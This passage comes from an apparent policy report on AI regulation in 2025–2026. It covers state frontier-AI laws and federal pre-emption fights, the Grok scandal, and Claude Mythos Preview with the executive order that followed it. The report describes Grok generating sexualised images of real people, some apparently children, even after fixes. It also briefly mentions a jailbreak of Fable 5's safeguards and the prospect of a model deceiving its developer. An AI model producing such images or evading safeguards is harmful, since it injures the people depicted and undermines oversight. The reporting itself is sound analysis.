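Trackers define AI bills differently, and none used here covers the whole period. For the years before ChatGPT, *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) cites nearly 150 bills introduced and identifies 19 enacted measures. Later counts of introductions come from the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, and MultiState, a company that follows state legislation. Counts of enacted laws come from Stanford HAI for 2023 and 2024 and from MultiState for 2025.

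| Period | Introduced | Enacted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | nearly 150 | 19 | Jacobson and colleagues |
| 2023 | 191 | 49 | Business Software Alliance; Stanford HAI |
| 2024 | nearly 700 | 131 | Business Software Alliance; Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | about 1,200 | 145 | MultiState |

Enactment rates calculated from the table are unreliable where the bill and law counts come from different organisations. For 2023, the Business Software Alliance counted 14 new laws, while Stanford HAI counted 49. Both 2025 figures come from one tracker and give an enactment rate of about 12 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for AI bills in Congress in 2024. The rise between 2023 and 2024 is more impressive because Texas and three other states hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, from May 2026, reported hundreds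 of new bills and dozens of new laws in the recent period.

Very few of these concern frontier models. Many deal with deepfakes, chatbots for children, or the state's own use of software. Newsom signed a batch of bills on 30 September 2026. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the batch included limits on firing workers by AI alone and a requirement that companies selling synthetic genes check their customers.

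### How AI became a partisan matter

Jacobson and colleagues studied why early state bills on AI won votes from both parties. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed the hearings, debates and votes on four bills that became law between 2019 and 2022.

In the survey, 65 percent of respondents preferred to start regulating AI rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed about what government should do. Formal regulation appealed to 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to want more AI expertise in government.

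The laws show the same division emerging. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Bail companies, whose business such software threatened, had helped draft the bill. Its first version required proof that the software was free of bias, but some legislators thought such bias was imaginary. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency instead, and the bill then passed unanimously.

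In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews passed easily, but a group of Republicans voted against a 2021 proposal that some employers also report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with insurers and civil rights groups on opposing sides. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition in policing and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics had spoken or written in its favour, and the bill did not fit entirely within the old argument about crime.

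In what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", a sponsor chooses which existing policy field to attach AI to, and the bill inherits that field's supporters and disputes. Bills that address a new, vague risk and impose light duties can keep the support of both parties. Bills about racial equity or the size of government bring out positions that legislators already hold. The researchers warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a notice requirement as the most they will allow while Democrats see it as a minimum.

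The evidence for such a general account is thin. Only about 2 percent of legislators replied, none of them from California, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The study's cases are all laws that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict killed a bill. It also ends before the frontier bills began. SB 1047 does not fit the pattern well, since Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office and argued largely among themselves. However, the move from banning releases in SB 1047 to requiring disclosure in SB 53 looks somewhat like the change that saved the Idaho bill.

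### The attempts to override state law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of broadband funding, to fit the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter version, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate struck it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

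That autumn, supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence act, which also carried the DeepSeek bans, but congressional leaders left it out. Trump then signed his December order. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and it put some broadband grants to those states at risk. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on judges and on how much a state wants the money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws. By July members of both parties had proposed federal frameworks, including a draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

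None of this had displaced the frontier laws by late 2026. New York was registering developers under the RAISE Act in November, which suggests that Congress had not overridden it.

The case for pre-emption starts with the number of AI bills, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put at more than 1,000 in the first four months of 2025. Its witness warned a House subcommittee that May of innovators squeezed between EU rules and a "Sacramento Effect", in which one large state's rules become everybody's. On this view, fifty sets of state rules would burden small companies most and help China. A second argument is that no state has the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help to build a weapon.

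Opponents reply that the 2025 proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal standard. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. Most introduced bills also fail, and frontier safety so far has three similar rulebooks. A developer can satisfy them all by meeting the strictest rule on each point. The patchwork complaint is stronger for hiring, insurance and consumer chatbots, where definitions vary much more.

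SB 53 already addresses much of this dispute. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own. It also bars California's cities and counties from making new rules on the same subject, so the legislature evidently saw some merit in the argument against a patchwork of rules, at least within the state.

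### Reverse federalism

OpenAI has proposed that large states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, without an act of Congress. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) writes that the laws should all require published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He thinks states should leave national security and highly technical testing to federal experts.

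Lehane told Politico that the approach was modeled on data privacy, where industry lobbyists secured near-identical laws in many states after Congress failed to act. Privacy campaigners regard those laws as gifts to the companies, particularly because people cannot sue under them. SB 53 likewise lets only the Attorney General enforce its fines.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI had also subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had special influence. Calvin was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits, because he had expected the company to push for a copy of the California law without audits. In September 2026, OpenAI also supported SB 813 and AB 1405, over the objections of the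 Business Software Alliance, and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do.

Whether that reflects a change of view or a strategy is hard to tell from outside, and may not matter much to the outcome. If the aim was to keep state laws light, the Illinois audits are a substantial concession. They are still much weaker than SB 1047, since an audit that finds a serious danger does not by itself stop a release. One limit of the plan is that all three states have Democratic governors and legislatures. A single act of Congress could also override all three laws.

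| Entry | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Event | None that began the series; Mythos Preview (April 2026) and the July 2026 break-in came before the latest steps |
| Attention | State AI bills rose from nearly 150 in 2019 to 2022 to about 1,200 in 2025 |
| Agenda | SB 1047 introduced in February 2024; experts' report in June 2025; attempts at pre-emption from May 2025 |
| Decision | Veto of SB 1047 (September 2024); SB 53 (September 2025), the RAISE Act (December 2025), SB 315 (July 2026), SB 813 and AB 1405 (September 2026); Newsom's order to agencies (September 2026) |
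| What remained | SB 53 in force since January 2026; New York's and Illinois's laws due in January 2027, with Illinois audits from 2028; no ban on releasing a dangerous model; no federal law overriding them by late 2026 |

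## Grok's sexualised images, 2025 to 2026

Around New Year 2026, people on X, Elon Musk's social network, used its chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. The harm was public and the victims could recognise themselves, whereas the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois guard against disasters that have not happened. Regulators opened cases within weeks, and the US Senate passed a bill without opposition. Eleven months later, neither the British nor the EU case against X had produced a ruling, and the House of Representatives had not voted on the bill.

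### What Grok allowed

Musk's AI company, xAI, had built Grok into X and bought the platform in March 2025. By late December, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*, anyone could type a request under another person's photo and Grok would produce a realistic altered version. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users had Grok make images of children undressed and in sexualised positions.

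The research group AI Forensics studied Grok images posted between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53 percent showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, according to Computer Weekly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, for a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated about 6,700 images an hour, The Decoder reported. That rate would produce about 1.4 million images in nine days, so the last two estimates are roughly consistent.

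CCDH also estimated, by projecting from a sample, that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. Vergnolle calls these images child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's category is looser than the legal one.

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. Techdirt recounts that he replied "perfect" to a Grok image of his own head on a figure in a bikini, and later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". On 9 January X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that the account would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothes, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes still got sexualised images, even when they told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's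 *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The episode fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT or R1 does, because the harm had already happened and the public and officials learned of it at the same time. But it was hardly an accident, since xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for its image tool, and Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

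### Regulators who did not need a new law

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to reply, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It could investigate because the Online Safety Act of 2023 had required platforms since March 2025 to protect users from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

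The Act covers services where users share content with one another, and a chatbot on its own may not count as one. Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom found that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images, but not xAI for building the system that made them. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, and in February the government promised to bring chatbots under the Act.

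The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to send the Commission a report before adding a feature that would critically change those risks. The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* lists this reporting duty among those X may have breached. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

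Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) reported that the Commission had ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026. The Commission did not order immediate changes, and heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains that it saw no need to because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters. X's partial fix seems to have made the case less urgent, much as Kingdon thought a weak measure could close a policy window.

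Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X gave assurances.

### Bills that were already written

Congress had acted on sexual deepfakes before Grok's images appeared, passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Mintz's *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law* (2025) describes it as the first US law to substantially regulate a type of AI-generated content. The act made it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI fakes, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

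The Act had large gaps in January 2026. Its removal duty did not start until May, and it criminalises publishing an image but not building a system that makes one. The image must also show uncovered intimate parts or explicit sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside the Act. Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026) quoted campaigners who said the law was "not doing enough to cover this".

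Their preferred remedy was the DEFIANCE Act. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, it would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake without consent, or who requested and received one. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was tied to assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January, the day after Ofcom opened its case. Unanimous consent needs no hearing or recorded vote, but a single senator can block it.

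It is unclear how far the bill would apply to xAI. Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes* notes that it would not prevent Grok from making such images, but could make creating or hosting them very expensive. One think tank that supports the bill says it targets the people responsible and leaves platforms alone. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to an earlier version in 2024 because platforms that tried in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The bill requires that a defendant knew of the lack of consent or recklessly ignored it, and courts would have to decide how that applies to a company whose software generates the images at a user's request.

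In June 2025 Britain's Parliament made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult, but ministers did not bring the provision into force until early February 2026. A planned ban on "nudification" tools also predated the peak of the scandal, and Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, asked whether it would cover a general-purpose system like Grok.

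The newest rule is the EU's ban on AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill meant to lighten the rules. The Commission's proposal, made a few weeks before the scandal, did not include it. Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the omnibus through the European Parliament, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaching the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

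### Quick to start, slow to finish

These responses started quickly because almost nobody defended the images, and nobody had to predict whether Grok could cause harm, as legislators must when they write rules for frontier models. Campaigners were also organised, as Birkland's earthquake experts had been. They could count the images within days and already had a bill to recommend.

Deciding whether a company broke the law has taken much longer.

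| Response | Position before the scandal | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's case against X | Duties in force since March 2025 | Open; no provisional finding by the last update in October |
| European Commission's case against X | Digital Services Act binding on X since 2023 | Open, with no decision |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed in May 2025 | Fully in force since May 2026 |
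| DEFIANCE Act | Passed by the Senate in 2024, then again under consideration | Passed by the Senate again; no House vote |
| UK offence of creating fake intimate images | Enacted but not in force | In force since February 2026 |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Not yet proposed by the Commission | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Minnesota ban on nudification technology | Bill introduced in 2025 | Enacted; xAI sued in July to block it |

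In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's handling of illegal content and complaints, the part that concerns Grok's images of undressed people. It had found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography, and X fixed the fault. Ofcom said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and it made no finding on X's duties to children.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, IT-Online reported, not over Grok's images. Vergnolle argues that if the EU cannot enforce its law against child abuse images, which are hardly disputed to be illegal, it will struggle with contested subjects such as disinformation. The Commission is also under pressure from the US administration to enforce the law less strictly. Technical arguments may explain some of the delay,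 since the Commission has to establish whether Grok counts as part of X's service. Vergnolle concludes that it does, or that it is at least a related system that X should have assessed.

The new ban could have the same weakness. The day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but small foreign websites will be harder to fine than xAI.

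American law enforcement has acted against individuals more than against xAI. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Victims are suing xAI, and xAI has sued a user. xAI also argues that Minnesota's ban violates the First Amendment. Techdirt writer Mike Masnick, who has no sympathy for Grok, calls that law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks xAI has a good case. Legislators introduced the bill months before the scandal, so it is not a good example for people who distrust rules made in alarm.

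### Did the event or the prepared law matter more?

An earlier scandal broke out in June 2019 over DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs. Its developer withdrew it within days. Congress passed no law against such tools, and no American regulator had authority over them.

In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. Senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act within days, and the Senate passed it that July. Tech.co's *Anti-Deepfake Law Passes US Senate Unanimously* predicted similar support in the House, but the House never voted on it. Ofcom could not have brought a case like its current one when the images spread, because X's duties under the Online Safety Act were more than a year away.

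A third comparison involves the same law, regulator and chatbot. In mid-2025 Grok posted antisemitic material on X. The Commission asked X about this in a September request for information about Grok, but it did not open a formal case on the chatbot until the sexualised images appeared. The existing law made action possible, and the scale and plain illegality of the images probably explain why the Commission went further.

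The two American bills complicate this explanation. Both passed the Senate without opposition in 2024 and died in the House. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose lead sponsor was Republican Ted Cruz, became law the next year without a scandal nearly as large as Grok's. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes how Melania Trump joined a meeting with victims and President Trump promised Congress he would sign the bill. The DEFIANCE Act remains stalled despite the much larger Grok scandal in 2026.

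Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a Politico report that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny a victory to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its lead House sponsor and a possible Democratic presidential candidate. Politico's four sources had worked on the bill, so they had reason to blame its opponents. But Laurel Lee, the lead Republican sponsor, also expressed concern about the delay, and Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan called the bill very important but gave no date for action. Personal rivalry cannot fully explain the delay, because the House also ignored the bill in 2024. Some Republicans may share Lummis's worry about lawsuits.

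The bill has nearly 60 co-sponsors in the House, but when Semblen searched for members' own statements, it found eight in favour, none against and 525 with no stated position. With support this shallow, leaders risk little by ignoring the bill. In January, Axios reported that advocates expected movement in the House within a week. On 17 November, the celebrity Paris Hilton, a victim of leaked images and deepfakes, returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

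| Entry | Grok's sexualised images |
|---|---|
| Event | From late December 2025, Grok altered photos of real people on request; X restricted it on 9 and 14 January 2026 |
| Attention | Worldwide coverage in early January; estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |
| Agenda | Ofcom's investigation on 12 January and the Commission's on 26 January; the Senate returned to the DEFIANCE Act |
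| Decision | Temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; DEFIANCE Act passed by the Senate only; UK offence brought into force; EU ban on nudification systems |
| What remained | The EU ban and the UK offence; the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which predates the event; two open cases against X, with no fine over the images |

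## Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 executive order

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Hardly anybody could use the model, but it changed the course of the Trump administration, which until then had worked to remove both Biden's and the states' AI rules. Eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their strongest models to the government before release.

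### What Anthropic claimed

Attacking a system through its software requires finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a large advance in both with Claude Mythos Preview. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running that operating system, which is known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

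Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair their systems before other developers built equally capable models.

Calling a product dangerous also advertises it, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence. On about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, the model was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to thirteen months). The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but spending on the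 search had probably risen sharply too. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

The British government's AI Security Institute reached a compatible result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field that was already moving quickly.

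Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, nine days after Trump signed the order. Officials therefore acted before anyone had assembled the public evidence, although Anthropic had been discussing the model with them since before the announcement.

Because of those discussions, some officials knew about Mythos Preview before the public did, and Anthropic chose when to announce it. This makes it an odd fit for Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but in other ways it fits better than ChatGPT. Banks, hospitals and utilities could picture themselves as victims. Because Anthropic withheld the model, officials did not face a public already attached to it. Giving up sales also made Anthropic's warning easier to believe.

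### A roundtable and a meeting

On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that many of those present openly worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to set sensible limits in time.

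Members also brought up government data in chatbots, fake pornography, energy use, and military AI that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Members' concerns varied, as they had at Blumenthal's hearings in 2023.

On 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) notes that the government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

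The administration was also seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported that the White House called its meeting with Anthropic productive and promised similar talks with other AI companies, while Trump answered "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting. Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Bessent also met Wall Street executives about Mythos that month.

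### Ninety days become thirty

By May officials had drafted an order. It allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The White House planned a signing for 21 May and had already invited leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump then postponed the signing, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him.

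The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical, except that it cut the 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. Executive orders are easy to weaken because they are easy to issue. Wiener bargained over SB 1047 in public for months, whereas a few phone calls were reportedly enough to shorten the federal review by two thirds.

### What the order contains

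Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence against hackers. The three-page order tells agencies to protect government systems first and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

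The part of the order on frontier models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or that deceived its own developer, would fall outside the order if it were poor at hacking.

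The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose the partners who will get it early. Most news reports described the 30 days as running up to public release, which would normally come later. If the order had existed in April, officials could have examined Mythos Preview before Apple or JPMorganChase received it.

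The order gives the government no power to block a release. It expressly rules out using this section of the order to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty, and the order does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming. It also does not specify who would examine the models, since developers give access to "the Federal Government" in general.

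### Stopping a model by other means

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had just released both models. Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all customers in order to comply. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) relays a Reuters account of the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which cited a fear that foreign intelligence services, such as those of China and Russia, could use the models.

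Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, meaning a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this early access did not prevent the dispute. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it.

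In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Gao (2026) reports this in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* and quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who describes the result as a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. The events of June support her description. But export law is a poor substitute for a safety rule, because it concerns foreigners' access and would do nothing about an American criminal or an accident in an American laboratory.

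Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain what standards it used to judge models and why it had restricted Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The framework nobody could copy

Officials met their deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final. The next day, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies came to Washington to review it and learned that the White House would not publish it. Forlini's (2026) *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected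 to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials must keep submitted models in a high-security environment and log who uses them. Several officials share the review, and no single agency runs it. The administration encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release, which is later than the order's wording implies.

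A month later, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies were working partly from memory because the White House had not let them scan or photograph the final text. They still did not know whom to contact or who would examine their models. One source said of the definition of a frontier model that the government expects companies to know when they are building one. The framework also had no procedure for reporting incidents publicly, a gap that the July break-in at Hugging Face had made obvious.

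The secrecy of the White House's AI framework worried people across the political spectrum. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies absent from the briefing would not take part because they knew too little about the scheme. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the arrangement favours large firms. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticised it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed an open letter asking for the text.

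Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued in early September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of records, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The exemptions the government claimed for the framework include one for classified information, although The Next Web had reported in August that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified.

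The secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the framework works. Forlini named models that the government had dealt with before release, including GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, but those dealings came before officials finished the framework. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a hacking test would help developers game it and could help attackers, but that does not explain hiding which agency a company should call.

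### What happened to CAISI

CAISI seemed the obvious body to do this work. It already tested models for cyberattack risks, and on 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

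The June order does not mention CAISI, and it mentions CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only as a channel through which others consult the commerce secretary. About a week after the signing, news broke that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials and treats the order as a win for Cairncross and Bessent. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but pointed out that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

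The office also lost two directors between April and July. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. In August Khanna (2026), by then the senior Democrat on the select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to ask why the directors had left. The letter cites reports that the White House had forced out both men. The Commerce Department has given no public reason for Fall's departure.

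CAISI was still publishing in July, when it and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3. The assessment found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a task the administration itself had given it in 2025. CAISI had survived a change of president, but it lost influence a year later, when alarm about one of the dangers it existed to measure brought in more powerful agencies that wanted to take over the subject.

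### Measured against Biden's order

Biden's order was twelve times as long as Trump's and imposed one real obligation, a duty on developers to report information about their models. Both are on the same step of the scale of outcomes because they are executive orders, but in substance Trump's belongs a step lower, with the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Trump's order does go further in one respect, since it invites developers to provide access to the models themselves.

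Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was public and open to dispute, but Trump's is secret, so neither Congress nor a rival company can tell whether officials are applying it evenly. Trump's order might still be harder to undo, though no election has tested this yet. The NSA is a permanent agency with far more staff and money than CAISI, and a Democratic successor would have less reason to cancel pre-release testing than Trump had to cancel a Democrat's programme.

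### The event or the image

One explanation for the order is that Mythos frightened officials. The order's text supports this, since it covers hacking and no other danger, and its trusted partners closely resemble the members of Project Glasswing. The Treasury's leading role would be strange in a general AI policy, but makes sense if the worry was about banks. ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) states that concern over Mythos triggered the order, and Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) says the model partly inspired the draft that Trump had shelved.

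The other explanation is that Mythos suited a policy image the administration already held. Members of both parties had voiced concern about losing control of AI in June 2025, but no such order followed. The White House could act against hackers working for hostile states without seeming to regulate. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as cyber defence and a way to keep America's lead. The White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, as Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the order as an "early look" at security risks.

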